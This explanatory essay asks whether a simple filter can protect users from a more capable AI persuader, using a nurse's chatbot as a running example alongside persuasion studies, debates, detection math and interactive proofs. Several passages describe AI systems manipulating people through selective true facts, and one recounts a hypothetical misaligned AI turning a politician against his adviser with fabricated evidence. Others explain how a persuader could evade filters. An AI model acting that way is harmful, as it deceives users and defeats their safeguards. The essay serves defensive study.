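# Can a protective filter that is less capable than an AI persuader be trusted?

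## What is a weaker protective filter, and why would anyone want one?

A protective filter is a program that sits between a person and an AI system whose messages are meant to change what that person believes or does. It may block a message, label it, delay it or attach a warning. Spam filters have long done something similar for email. Conversational AI makes the job harder because it can reply to what the person says, and because AI systems have recently outperformed trained human persuaders in controlled experiments. Researchers therefore want to know whether a filter must be as capable as the system it guards against, or whether a simpler one would be enough.

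Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) describes a nurse who has told her employer's AI platform about her poor sleep, her burnout and her money troubles after a divorce. The hospital is short of staff and offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the chatbot whether to take them. If the company behind the chatbot has set it to fill shifts without telling her, it could encourage her to accept without lying. It could mention her overdue bills and calculate what she would earn from the shifts by the end of the month, but leave out the normal rate and her exhaustion.

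Her phone could also run a second program, far simpler than the chatbot. It has no information about her and cannot argue. It scans each of the chatbot's replies, and whenever one recommends an offer of work without stating the normal rate, it adds a one-line reminder to look the rate up. The chatbot is the persuader, an AI system that tries to change the user's mind through its messages and may have aims hostile to her. The second program is the filter, called weaker because it is less capable than the persuader.

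*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports an experiment close to the nurse's situation, in which 233 people took advice on purchases and personal conflicts. They talked to a neutral agent, an agent with a hidden objective, or an agent with a hidden objective that also used established psychological tactics. Both agents with hidden objectives shifted people's preferences significantly, and the one without the tactics could sway people as well as the one with them. A filter that detects only established tactics might therefore miss much of what sways people.

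### Persuasion and manipulation

A filter needs a description of what it is meant to stop, and "persuasion" is too broad because it includes a doctor talking a patient out of smoking. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence on beliefs or actions that a person could at least in theory resist, which separates it from coercion. The term covers both manipulation and rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence.

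They define AI output as manipulative if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making in the process. In short, manipulation is persuasion that works by misleading people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons they could inspect and accept. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case, so a message can manipulate people without containing a false statement.

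El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session. The nurse's chatbot is even harder to classify, since each sentence it writes may be true. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* offers a hunch that AI persuasion may often work without explicit lies, by highlighting some evidence and omitting the rest. Whether that misrepresents information depends on what the reader needed to know, which a program given only the message cannot easily determine.

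A Google DeepMind team applied the definition in experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the attempt to get round someone's reasoning, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm occurs if the attempt changes a belief or a choice in a way that harms the person. The team ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, covering public policy, finance and health. In one condition, they gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and told it to use manipulative cues. In another, they gave it the covert goal without telling it to use those cues, and told it not to deceive. A control group read slanted information cards instead of talking to a model.

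The model did change beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. A filter that reads messages can observe only the process, while the user cares mostly about the outcome. Counting suspicious phrases is therefore a better guide to the adviser's conduct than to the user's danger. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that rational persuasion can also end badly, as when someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing about an allergy. Even a perfect manipulation detector would let that advice through, because the advice isn't manipulative.

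Every real filter makes mistakes, and two rates measure them. The detection rate is the share of manipulative messages that the filter catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages, or harmless advisers, that it wrongly treats as manipulative. Neither rate means much alone, since a filter that warns about everything has a detection rate of 100%. In an invented example, a filter checks 1,000 messages, of which 20 are manipulative. It catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, which produces 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones. About three warnings in four are mistaken, and a user who notices this will probably stop reading them.

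### The dilemma

The natural guard against a very capable persuader is another capable AI system. It could follow the argument about shifts, notice the missing pay rate and perhaps infer why the chatbot omitted it. But then the nurse depends on two systems whose aims she cannot check. Nobody knows for sure whether a capable AI system pursues the aims that its makers and users intend, a problem called alignment uncertainty. A guard with an aim of its own would in effect be a second persuader, and it would be well placed to influence her because she would read its messages as protection. The forum post on misaligned AIs adds that AI systems may not be able to catch each other's lies.

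A simple filter avoids much of this. The pay-rate rule on the nurse's phone might be twenty lines of code, which makes it auditable, meaning an outsider could read the code and establish in advance what it will do. But a simple rule is easier for a clever opponent to evade. A chatbot that has encountered the rule before could state the normal rate in the ninth paragraph, or describe the shifts so that the rule no longer detects an offer of work. Small AI models that watch a conversation and warn the user fall between these extremes, and researchers have begun to test them under the name "wardens". A small model is weaker than the persuader but can't be audited the way twenty lines of code can, so it is an open question how much of the alignment doubt its size removes.

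A trustworthy filter must therefore work well enough and serve the user, and it can do one without the other. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws the same distinction for AI assistants. It separates competence trust, or trust that an assistant has the skills for its task, from alignment trust, or trust that the assistant or its developers have the right motives. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) likewise make justified trust depend on both competence and alignment.

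If the company that sells the scheduling software also supplies the nurse's filter, the filter might be excellent at spotting scams from outsiders but never flag the company's own offers, so it would work without serving her interests. If her union writes a filter that reacts only to the word "urgent", nobody would need to doubt that it was meant to serve her, but it would hardly ever help. The case for weaker filters is that it's easier to establish whom a simple program serves. Most of the doubts about them concern whether they work well enough to help.

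How well a filter must work depends on how much harm a miss would do and what protection the user would otherwise have. A filter that stops half of all attempts would be a real gain for the nurse, who can turn down next week's shifts. It would be poor protection for someone about to transfer her savings, especially if she relaxed because the warning light stayed off.

### Three kinds of filter

Filters differ in what they look at, and this largely settles how much capability they need.

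A content check judges what a message says. For example, a spam filter reads an email and finds the wording of a scam. The nurse's pay-rate rule is a crude content check, and a warden model is a sophisticated one. The gap in capability does the most harm in content checks, because the persuader chooses the words that the filter must judge.

An origin check verifies who sent a message or how it was made, without evaluating its content. A web browser does this when it confirms that a page comes from the bank named on it. For the nurse, an origin check might show that her employer's contractor runs the chatbot. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether the advice is good, because a genuine sender can still mislead.

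An action rule sets a fixed limit on what can happen after a message, regardless of the message's content. Some banks, for example, hold a first payment to a new recipient for a day. A similar rule could stop the nurse from accepting any shift until the morning after a chat about it. Because the rule doesn't depend on what was said in the chat, no phrasing can change how it applies. But the persuader can keep trying to persuade her until the morning, and she is worse off for the delay whenever the advice was good.

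### How persuasive AI systems are now

Ordinary caution might be enough protection against an AI that persuades no better than a mediocre salesman. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI persuaders are better than that. The study comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the team ran four preregistered experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

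In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age, from 0 to 100. The participant then chatted with a persuader for a median of about 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The researchers compared the results with those from a neutral chat about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue by supplying information.

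In most groups of human persuaders, the best performers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters voted on which issues to use. All of them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

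| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 4 days' notice, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of paid preparation, plus practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

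The last row comes from a comparison within a single experiment. Measured the same way, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching, so coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI average.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser. In the June version of the paper, the canvassers raised donations by 6.4 pence over the neutral chat, and the AI raised them by 17.2 pence.

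The AI systems in these experiments were "superhuman" in the limited sense that, on average, they moved opinion further than every group of people the researchers could train and pay. Their average effect was still only about 13 points on a 100-point scale, far from being able to persuade anyone of anything. The stakes were low, and the human persuaders were strangers to their audience and had to type. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's lead may not extend to speech or to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. The instructions asked for information, so the experiments measured something nearer to rational persuasion than to manipulation, though the accuracy of that information varied widely between models.

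Much of the AI's superhuman persuasiveness seems to have come from volume. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. The role of volume is encouraging for simple filters in one respect, because a crude program can count words and seconds, whereas detecting a subtle reading of the victim's psychology might take an equally subtle program. But even with those limits, the AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater. And a filter that tried to verify 37 claims in 14 minutes would have to check one about every 23 seconds.

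The effects also fade. David Rand, a senior author on earlier experiments with voters, told AFP that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026, after a median of 4.5 to 10 months, the shifts in attitude had shrunk substantially and the effect on donations was no longer detectable. Fading helps less when a single decision does the damage, such as signing a contract or making a bank transfer.

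Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, doubts that AI's success at persuading people in experiments will lead to much real-world influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. In the experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot. He also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, which is a saving but not a dramatic one.

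The American midterm elections of November 2026 gave this argument some support. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found little trace of AI persuasion in them. One campaign that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message reported that only 1.7% of those it targeted replied. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, yet Democrats did about four points better in key races than the polls predicted, the opposite of what we would expect if the advertising had worked. The polling evidence is weak, because many other things affect an election, but the response rate bears directly on Simon's point about attention.

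His argument is strongest when strangers send unwanted messages to people with settled opinions. The nurse, by contrast, opened the conversation herself, has confided in the chatbot for months, and has not yet made up her mind about the shifts.

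## Does recognising manipulation take as much skill as producing it?

The filter on the nurse's phone sees the same words she does. In 2021, two AI safety researchers argued over how clever such a filter must be to judge them. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the practice of training language models on human feedback, had published a short story about AI systems slipping out of human control. In the story, most people never meet dangerous AI persuasion, because AI systems on their own side look at each message first. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about the philosophical problems of AI, asked in the comments how that could work.

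### Christiano's claim of parity

Christiano answered that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as generating one. The clearest case is an attacker who drafts many messages, predicts how each would affect the target, and sends the one with the strongest predicted effect. A defender who predicts equally well can read that message and predict the same effect. If the message would probably lead Christiano to act for a reason he wouldn't endorse, the defender has grounds to block it or attach a caution. The caution would explain the error if the message contains a false claim, and if it contains a threat, the defender would help him stick to his preferred policy on threats.

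He backed this up with a small formal argument. Suppose an assistant acts on the nurse's behalf and tries to follow X, the judgement she would reach about the extra shifts after ideal reflection. Nobody can observe X, so the assistant makes a best guess, X″, based on X′, the judgement she actually reaches. The chatbot sends a message that pushes X′ upwards in order to raise X″. But an assistant that knows everything the chatbot knows also knows how far the message tends to push her, and can allow for that. If the message reliably adds 10 points to her rating of the shifts on a 100-point scale and she reports 60, the assistant works with 50. The chatbot can't expect to move X″ in a direction it chooses, because the assistant has already discounted every effect the chatbot could foresee.

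The argument works only if the defender knows what the attacker knows, and a weaker filter usually won't. If the message adds 10 points and the assistant thinks it adds only 4, the other 6 go uncorrected. The argument also covers only the decisions that the assistant makes for the nurse. If she decides for herself, all 10 points still affect her decision unless she reads a warning and corrects for them.

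Christiano himself named other gaps. Nobody has a definition of ideal reflection, and an attacker may know things about other people that the defender doesn't. The defender must also cover every line of attack, because an attacker needs only one. But he thought defenders had some advantages that don't depend on judging messages well. People can ignore strangers, and attackers usually can't force text in front of them. Recipients could also demand a deposit or legal liability from anyone who wants their attention, so an attacker would pay even if the attack was discovered only afterwards. He thought filtering was the smaller part of the protection. Overall, he thought the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, although it didn't seem especially hard in principle, and he compared it to computer security.

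If recognising manipulation takes as much skill as producing it, a filter as capable as the persuader may be able to protect its user. A less capable filter may not, which is a problem for anyone who wants a weaker filter because they can't trust a strong one.

### Dai's objections

Dai imagined an attack in which he told his AI assistant to talk to Christiano in his name, over a very long period if necessary, until Christiano adopted some religion or moral theory and began to spread it. The assistant would avoid anything that a filter might flag. Friends who discuss morality also change each other's minds over the years. Dai asked how a filter would distinguish such a campaign from an ordinary friendship, and he wanted an example of a sentence the filter might show the user.

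Philosophy and morals add a difficulty beyond disguise, because nobody knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions about philosophical problems. A planned conversation could therefore lead Christiano to a false conclusion that neither he nor his AI could recognise as false. Dai had described this in an earlier post as an asymmetry between attack and defence. An attacker can measure success by checking whether the target has accepted the new view, and AI systems learn quickly when success is easy to measure. A defender has no such test, because it is unclear what separates manipulation from useful discussion.

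Dai then tried to design the filter himself. It might keep a statistical model of what he would naturally say, and treat anything unusual for him as a sign that an AI had manipulated him. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If Dai reached a surprising conclusion and wanted to discuss it, his own AI might warn him that Christiano's AI would become more suspicious and might block him, so he might keep the thought to himself. Dai feared that a society's moral views would come to depend more on what its filters expected and let pass than on what people thought. Mistakes in the filters would be hard to correct, since anyone who proposed a correction might look like another attacker.

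A crude filter is safer than a sophisticated one on this point. The nurse's pay-rate rule doesn't model what she or anyone else ought to think, and it adds a line to a message instead of blocking it. The danger Dai described comes from filters that are good enough for people to rely on and strict enough to penalise anything unexpected.

### What a series of messages reveals

Christiano said he had in mind a different kind of filter, one that would look at the likely effects of what someone says rather than try to work out whether the speaker was malicious. He also thought he and Dai were discussing different situations. He had pictured people under attack while going about their ordinary business, and Dai had pictured people trying to settle hard moral questions together while some of them sabotaged the effort. Christiano hoped people could postpone such questions until the dangerous period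 was over, and in the meantime tell their AI systems not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. But he worried that people would keep arguing online and switch the protection off.

The most important reply for weaker filters is that repetition makes manipulation easier to detect. Suppose the attacker drafts a few messages that a person might plausibly write, and always sends the one that pushes the target furthest towards some conclusion. Any single message could have come up by chance, but after several, a defender can see that the errors keep favouring the same conclusion. Christiano assumed a defender as skilled as the attacker here too, but repetition should also help a less skilled one. A toy calculation gives an idea of how much.

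Suppose each message has a true effect on the reader, scaled so that the effects of honest messages follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The attacker drafts 100 messages whose effects follow the same distribution and sends the one with the largest effect, which is about 2.5 on average. The filter can't observe the effect, so it computes a score on the same scale. The correlation between score and effect, r, measures the filter's skill. At r = 1 the score equals the effect, and at r = 0 it is pure noise. The filter flags every score above 2.33, which only 1% of honest messages exceed.

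Even a perfect filter catches only 63% of single messages, because there is about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that all 100 of the attacker's drafts fall below the threshold. At r = 0.7, the attacker's chosen message scores only about 1.75 on average, and the filter catches 23%. At r = 0.3, the average score is 0.75 and the filter catches 5%, barely better than flagging messages at random.

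The filter does much better if it averages its scores over a conversation, because averaging divides the noise by the square root of the number of messages but leaves the attacker's bias unchanged. Over 20 messages, an honest speaker's average score has a standard deviation of 1/√20, or about 0.22, so the threshold for 1% false positives falls from 2.33 to 0.52. The attacker's average score at r = 0.3 is still 0.75, so the filter catches about 86% of such attackers.

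| Filter's skill (r) | Attacker caught from 1 message | From 5 messages | From 20 messages | Honest speaker with a good case flagged from 20 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 63% | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 23% | 98% | over 99% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 25% | 86% | 16% |

In this model, a less skilled filter can make up for its weakness by seeing more messages, but only if the user takes long enough to decide. The weakest filter reaches a 50% chance of catching the attacker at about the tenth message, and the nurse may have accepted the shifts by then.

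The values of r are invented, though a value well above zero is plausible. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) mention an experiment in which models' judgements of persuasiveness correlated fairly well with people's. This worries them because such judgements give developers an inexpensive way to train persuaders, but a filter could use them too.

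### The honest speaker with a good case

The 86% depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the filter's errors are independent from message to message. A filter that scores a persuader's style wrongly will probably do so every time, and averaging across messages doesn't remove an error they all share. If half of the noise in the weakest filter's scores were shared across the whole conversation, the filter would have to raise its threshold to keep false positives at 1%, and it would catch only about 11% of attackers over 20 messages.

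The calculation also assumes that the attacker chooses messages without regard to the filter. An attacker that could run the filter on its own drafts would discard any the filter flagged.

The remaining assumption, that honest speakers' messages have an average effect of zero, is the least realistic. Suppose a colleague tells the nurse, accurately, that the shifts pay far below the normal rate and that she has looked exhausted for weeks. These messages will move the nurse because the facts support them. If such messages have an average effect of 1 without any selection among drafts, then over 20 messages the weakest filter wrongly flags 16% of such colleagues, the filter with r = 0.7 flags 79%, and the perfect filter flags 98% (last column of the table).

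So a better filter treats the honest colleague worse, because it scores a message by how far it moves the reader, and a good case moves readers too. If her case were strong enough to have an average effect of 2.5, the filter would flag her about as often as it flags the attacker. Predicting effects more accurately can't solve this, because the filter needs an estimate of how persuasive an honest person would be on this subject, and that depends on who is right.

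Christiano conceded something close to this. A defender as capable as the attacker can tell which of two messages pushes harder towards a conclusion. But because it hasn't seen the drafts the attacker rejected, it can't always tell whether a message pushes surprisingly hard or good reasoning leads that way. He thought the problem could arise only where the right conclusion depends on information that other people have and the user and her AI lack, or where the user deliberately leaves a question to a process that involves other people. Those cases include a great deal of ordinary advice. For example, the hospital knows how short of staff it is and what it would pay someone else for the same shifts, but the nurse's filter doesn't have that information.

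### Barnes's proposal

A filter that avoids this mistake would have to judge both how strongly a message persuades and why. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded the evaluation group METR, proposed such systems, which would separate manipulative content from usefully informative content at scale so that people could filter what they read. She also wanted ways to tell which AI systems manipulate and which inform, so that society could ban the manipulative ones or attach disclaimers to them. She was less hopeful about tools such as lessons in critical thinking, which she thought were unlikely to scale well.

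The obstacle Barnes describes resembles Dai's asymmetry. To train a persuader, a company can ask people after each conversation whether the AI persuaded them. She calculated that $100 million would pay for about 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. Training a model to explain things correctly costs more, because experts have to check each explanation. A commenter on her post added that the gap is widest in philosophy. Labellers there can report being persuaded as easily as in any other field, the commenter argued, but nobody has much idea what makes an explanation correct.

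Barnes wrote that building a protective filter would mean solving both the capability problem and the alignment problem of truth-tracking AI, and then showing users that they could trust the result. She did not assume that the filter could be weak. She wanted people to start on tools such as a browser extension that would rewrite a text to keep its ideas and remove its charm, and that would let developers swap in stronger models as they appeared. Filters like these would match the persuaders in capability as both improved, and a user would have to trust them about as much as any other capable AI system.

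Barnes also thought that truth-tracking filters can protect people from powerful AI persuasion if they adopt the filters before it arrives. If persuasion comes first, in her view, whoever controls it can take over any attempt to guarantee honest AI and use it for their own purposes. The AI systems that out-argued champion debaters are still well short of what Barnes called highly competent persuasion. In her test, a person who knows that the AI may be lying talks to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is about an even chance that the person then trusts it above every other source for the next few days. In 2021 Barnes gave a 15% chance that this would become possible well before general human-level AI, and called her numbers very made-up.

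Her distinction between manipulative and informative content is hard to apply when information is what persuades. Temple Law School's *bots facts and persuasion* (2025) summarises an experiment that compared eight ways of instructing a model to persuade. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better than the other instructions, including storytelling. Up to 30% of its factual claims were wrong. A fact-checking filter might remove the false claims, but the persuader would still have chosen which true ones to include. Jones and Bergen give this selective use of facts as a case where the line between rational and manipulative persuasion may disappear, and they suggest that experiments may have to settle whether the distinction is valid at all.

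### Selected evidence from a trusted adviser

The 2026 forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting a powerful AI's advice will usually be in the user's interest, and that the main question is whether she will notice the rare occasion when the advice is wrong. On this view, people are wrong to picture AI persuasion as a salesman working on a reluctant customer.

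In the post's example, a busy politician's AI has an interest in turning him against a longtime human adviser. The AI earned his trust after he dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI reports that the adviser is undermining him. His chief of staff mentions that the adviser has often been absent. A think tank criticises the adviser's record in a report, and the politician receives emails from voters demanding action on an issue the adviser had told him to ignore. When he asks the AI for the opposing case, it gives him the weakest counterarguments available. Several of the sources trace back to the same AI, and the case against the adviser combines fabricated evidence with selective presentation.

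Averaging scores across messages, which made the weak filter effective earlier, works poorly against a trusted adviser. Suppose that only one of the adviser's 20 messages is the best of 100 and the other 19 are honest. The average score hardly moves, and the filter with r = 0.3 flags the conversation about 1.5% of the time, compared with 1% for an honest speaker and 86% for a persuader who pushes in every message. Even a perfect filter that averages scores flags only about 4% of these conversations. The perfect filter would do better judging the messages one at a time, but the weakest filter catches only 5% that way. The honest messages that keep the average low are also why the politician believes the dishonest one.

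The author assumes an AI far beyond present systems, one that outperforms people at all remote work and speeds up AI research a hundredfold. One commenter doubted that a somewhat weaker AI would do much harm. He argued that governments already rely on technical advisers who exaggerate the threats in their own field or have political biases, and democracies have survived this. He expected AI advisers to cause similar trouble unless decision-makers could no longer understand the issues at all, even with advisers who disagree with each other. In that case he would call the problem deference to a competent machine, and he found it odd to call it persuasion. The author replied that the AI might not need to be very persuasive, because most of its influence would come from its record of success and its control over what people read.

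If that is right, a filter that checks for persuasive skill is checking for the wrong thing. The nurse has confided in her chatbot for months, so one sentence of plain advice from it might be enough to persuade her. The pay-rate rule on her phone would still work, because it checks for a particular number that an honest adviser would have included, rather than for persuasive skill. But somebody had to foresee that omission and write the rule for it, and the rule wouldn't catch the chatbot's failure to mention her exhaustion.

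## Does it help that checking an answer is often easier than finding one?

If Christiano is right that recognising manipulation takes as much skill as producing it, manipulation differs from the many problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. For example, 10,403 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying each prime in turn, starting with 2, means ruling out 25 primes before reaching 101, but confirming that 101 × 103 is the answer takes one multiplication.

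Multiplying two primes is easier than recovering them from their product, and the gap widens as the primes grow. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method would let today's computers recover them from the product in a human lifetime. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives the everyday example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and little time to check. If protecting people from persuasion were like this, a weak filter could check the work of a strong persuader.

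### Certificates

Computer scientists call a piece of evidence such as the factor 101 a certificate. *The P versus NP Problem* (Cook, 2022) uses certificates to define NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. A problem is in NP if it has a fast checking procedure R(w, y), where w is a particular case of the problem and y is a certificate, and the answer for w is yes exactly when some short y passes the check. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of w. If the problem is whether w has a factor, R tests whether y lies between 1 and w and divides w exactly, so y = 101 passes for w = 10,403.

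P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Most specialists believe that NP contains problems outside P, but the Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* states that nobody has proved it. So even in mathematics, the gap between checking and finding is a conjecture, though a very well-supported one.

### A weak verifier and an unlimited prover

A checker can do more if it can ask questions. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) defined an interactive proof as an exchange between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier that must work quickly but can toss coins in secret. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement almost every time, while any prover has only a very small chance of convincing it of a false one.

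One of their examples also works with small numbers. When a whole number shares no factor with 15, dividing its square by 15 always leaves a remainder of 1 or 4. Suppose the prover claims, correctly, that no square leaves a remainder of 2. The verifier secretly squares a number that shares no factor with 15 and tosses a coin. On heads, it sends the remainder of the square, which is 1 or 4. On tails, it doubles the square first and sends that remainder, which is 2 or 8. The prover must then say how the coin fell, which it can always do because the two cases give different remainders.

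Now suppose the prover falsely claims that no square leaves a remainder of 4. On tails the verifier multiplies the square by 4, and the remainder is again 1 or 4. Heads produces each of these remainders just as often, so the prover can only guess how the coin landed. Its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

With 15, anyone could list the remainders. If the number has hundreds of digits and nobody knows its factors, no known method settles the claim quickly, but the verifier still only has to square, multiply and toss coins. In 1992 Adi Shamir showed that interactive proofs can cover every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take astronomically long.

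Interactive proofs are the strongest precedent for trusting a weaker checker. Goldwasser and colleagues write that the verifier doesn't have to trust the prover or know its program, and can rely on the randomness of its own coin tosses. A prover with hostile aims fails as often as any other prover with a false claim, so the verifier doesn't need to know whether the prover is aligned.

### Could a persuader prove that its message is harmless?

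The verifier can rely on its random coin flips because it has an exact statement to check, it can follow the proof, and the guarantee holds against every possible prover. A filter on the nurse's phone could be just as safe if the chatbot had to prove in the same way that its message will not manipulate the reader.

That statement is not exact, because whether a message manipulates someone depends partly on who reads it, while whether 10,403 has a factor depends only on the number. "Your gas bill is eleven days late" might be a useful reminder to one nurse and heavy pressure on another who lies awake over money. A designer could give the checking procedure a statistical model of the reader, but then the chatbot would only have to prove something about the model, not about the actual reader. *The Verification Horizon* describes the same difficulty in training AI systems to write code. Any verifier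 is a proxy for what people want, people never fully specify what they want, and training against the proxy widens the gap between the two. Cook makes a similar point about designing aeroplane wings and composing music, where even a fast method for solving NP problems would help only as far as someone could find an efficient way to recognise a good result.

Even with an exact definition of harmlessness, nobody knows what a proof of it would look like. It is easier to prove that a message is misleading. If the message contains a false sentence, that sentence and a reliable record contradicting it are a short proof. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, applies this idea to computer code. People are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but they can check a suspected bug far more easily if a second AI model points it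 out. Experiments on debate between AI systems build on a similar idea. A filter could use an untrusted AI helper in this way, because a false accusation would fail the check. But if the helper reports nothing, that is only weak evidence that the message is harmless, because the helper may have missed a problem or chosen not to report it.

Logic has the same imbalance. One case in which a formula is false is enough to show that it is not always true. Proving that a formula with 50 yes-or-no variables is always true may require checking about 10^15 cases, and Cook reports a conjecture that no proof system always offers a shortcut. A short proof can sometimes show that nothing has been left out. For example, a complete list of a number's prime factors shows that it has no others, because a theorem of arithmetic guarantees that there is only one such list. But no comparable theorem shows that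 a list of considerations about extra shifts is complete.

A guarantee against every prover would be even harder to get. The one-in-a-million figure follows from the probabilities of coin tosses, so it covers provers that nobody has thought of. Content checks are usually tested against particular persuaders, so a 99% detection rate in those tests might not hold for others. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) uses trained AI models as the prover and verifier, and calls the result a relatively narrow model of how agents of unequal capability interact. It also describes "rational proofs", in which the verifier pays the prover an amount that depends on their exchange. This can make honesty the best strategy for a prover that wants the payment, but a persuader might care more about the nurse's decision.

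Interactive proofs also protect the verifier from persuasion. The verifier compares numbers with its coin tosses, and nothing the prover sends can change the rule it uses to decide. A person lacks this protection, because a persuader could use the proof itself to persuade her. The filter would therefore have to check the proof without showing it to her.

### What a filter can check

Some parts of a persuasive message are easy to check. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) lists several easy checks for AI output in general. A calculator can confirm a sum, a proof assistant such as Lean can confirm each step of a formal proof, and clicking a link shows whether the cited page exists. The table applies checks like these to an invented message from the nurse's chatbot.

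| Part of the message | What a simple program can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Four shifts at $180 come to $720." | The multiplication | Whether $180 is a fair rate |
| "The handbook allows 'up to 48 hours a week'." | Whether the handbook contains those words | Whether the next sentence makes an exception |
| "Research shows that nurses adapt to extra shifts", with a link | Whether the linked page exists | Whether the research supports the claim, and whether other research contradicts it |
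| "You have two overdue bills." | Her bank records, if she gives it access | Why the message brings up the bills now |

A digital signature could also prove who sent the message.

These checks are more useful if the sender has to supply the evidence. The AI persuaders that beat champion debaters made claims faster than a fact-checker could investigate them. But if the persuader had to attach its sources, a program could compare dozens of quotations with those sources in seconds.

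A persuader can pass every one of these checks and still mislead by choosing which facts to mention. Suppose ten equally weighty facts bear on the nurse's decision, five for taking the shifts and five against. Each fact in favour doubles her odds that the shifts are a good idea, and each fact against halves them. If she starts at even odds and hears all ten, she ends where she started. If she hears only the five in favour and takes them at face value, she ends at 32 to 1, or about 97%, although every sentence she read was true. If she knew that the chatbot mentions only favourable facts, she should discount them, but neither she nor the filter can tell by how much without knowing what it left out. Emphasis and timing are even harder to check. The chatbot could put the overdue bills at the top of the message, or hold the message until she writes to it after a bad night.

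Selection is a problem only when a question has more than one true answer. The number 10,403 has only one pair of prime factors, so whoever supplies them has nothing to choose. There is also only one right answer if the nurse asks what four shifts at $180 would pay. But if she asks whether to take the shifts, the chatbot can choose among many true and checkable replies, and a certificate for each sentence doesn't limit which of them it chooses.

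One way around this is to replace a claim nobody can prove with a narrower one, as the pay-rate rule does. "This message omits nothing important" has no known certificate, but "this message gives the normal rate, and the figure matches the published pay scale" is exact and easy to check. The nurse's union could also require other items, such as the hours she has already worked that week, if there is an agreed record of them.

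### A filter that demands proof

A stricter filter could refuse any message without a checkable proof. It could reject hard cases instead of judging them, much as a customer can decline a contract she doesn't understand without finding the flaw in it, so a persuader would gain nothing by being obscure. The user would lose little when the question has a checkable answer. For example, a student who wants a proof of a theorem can reasonably reject anything that the proof checker Lean doesn't accept.

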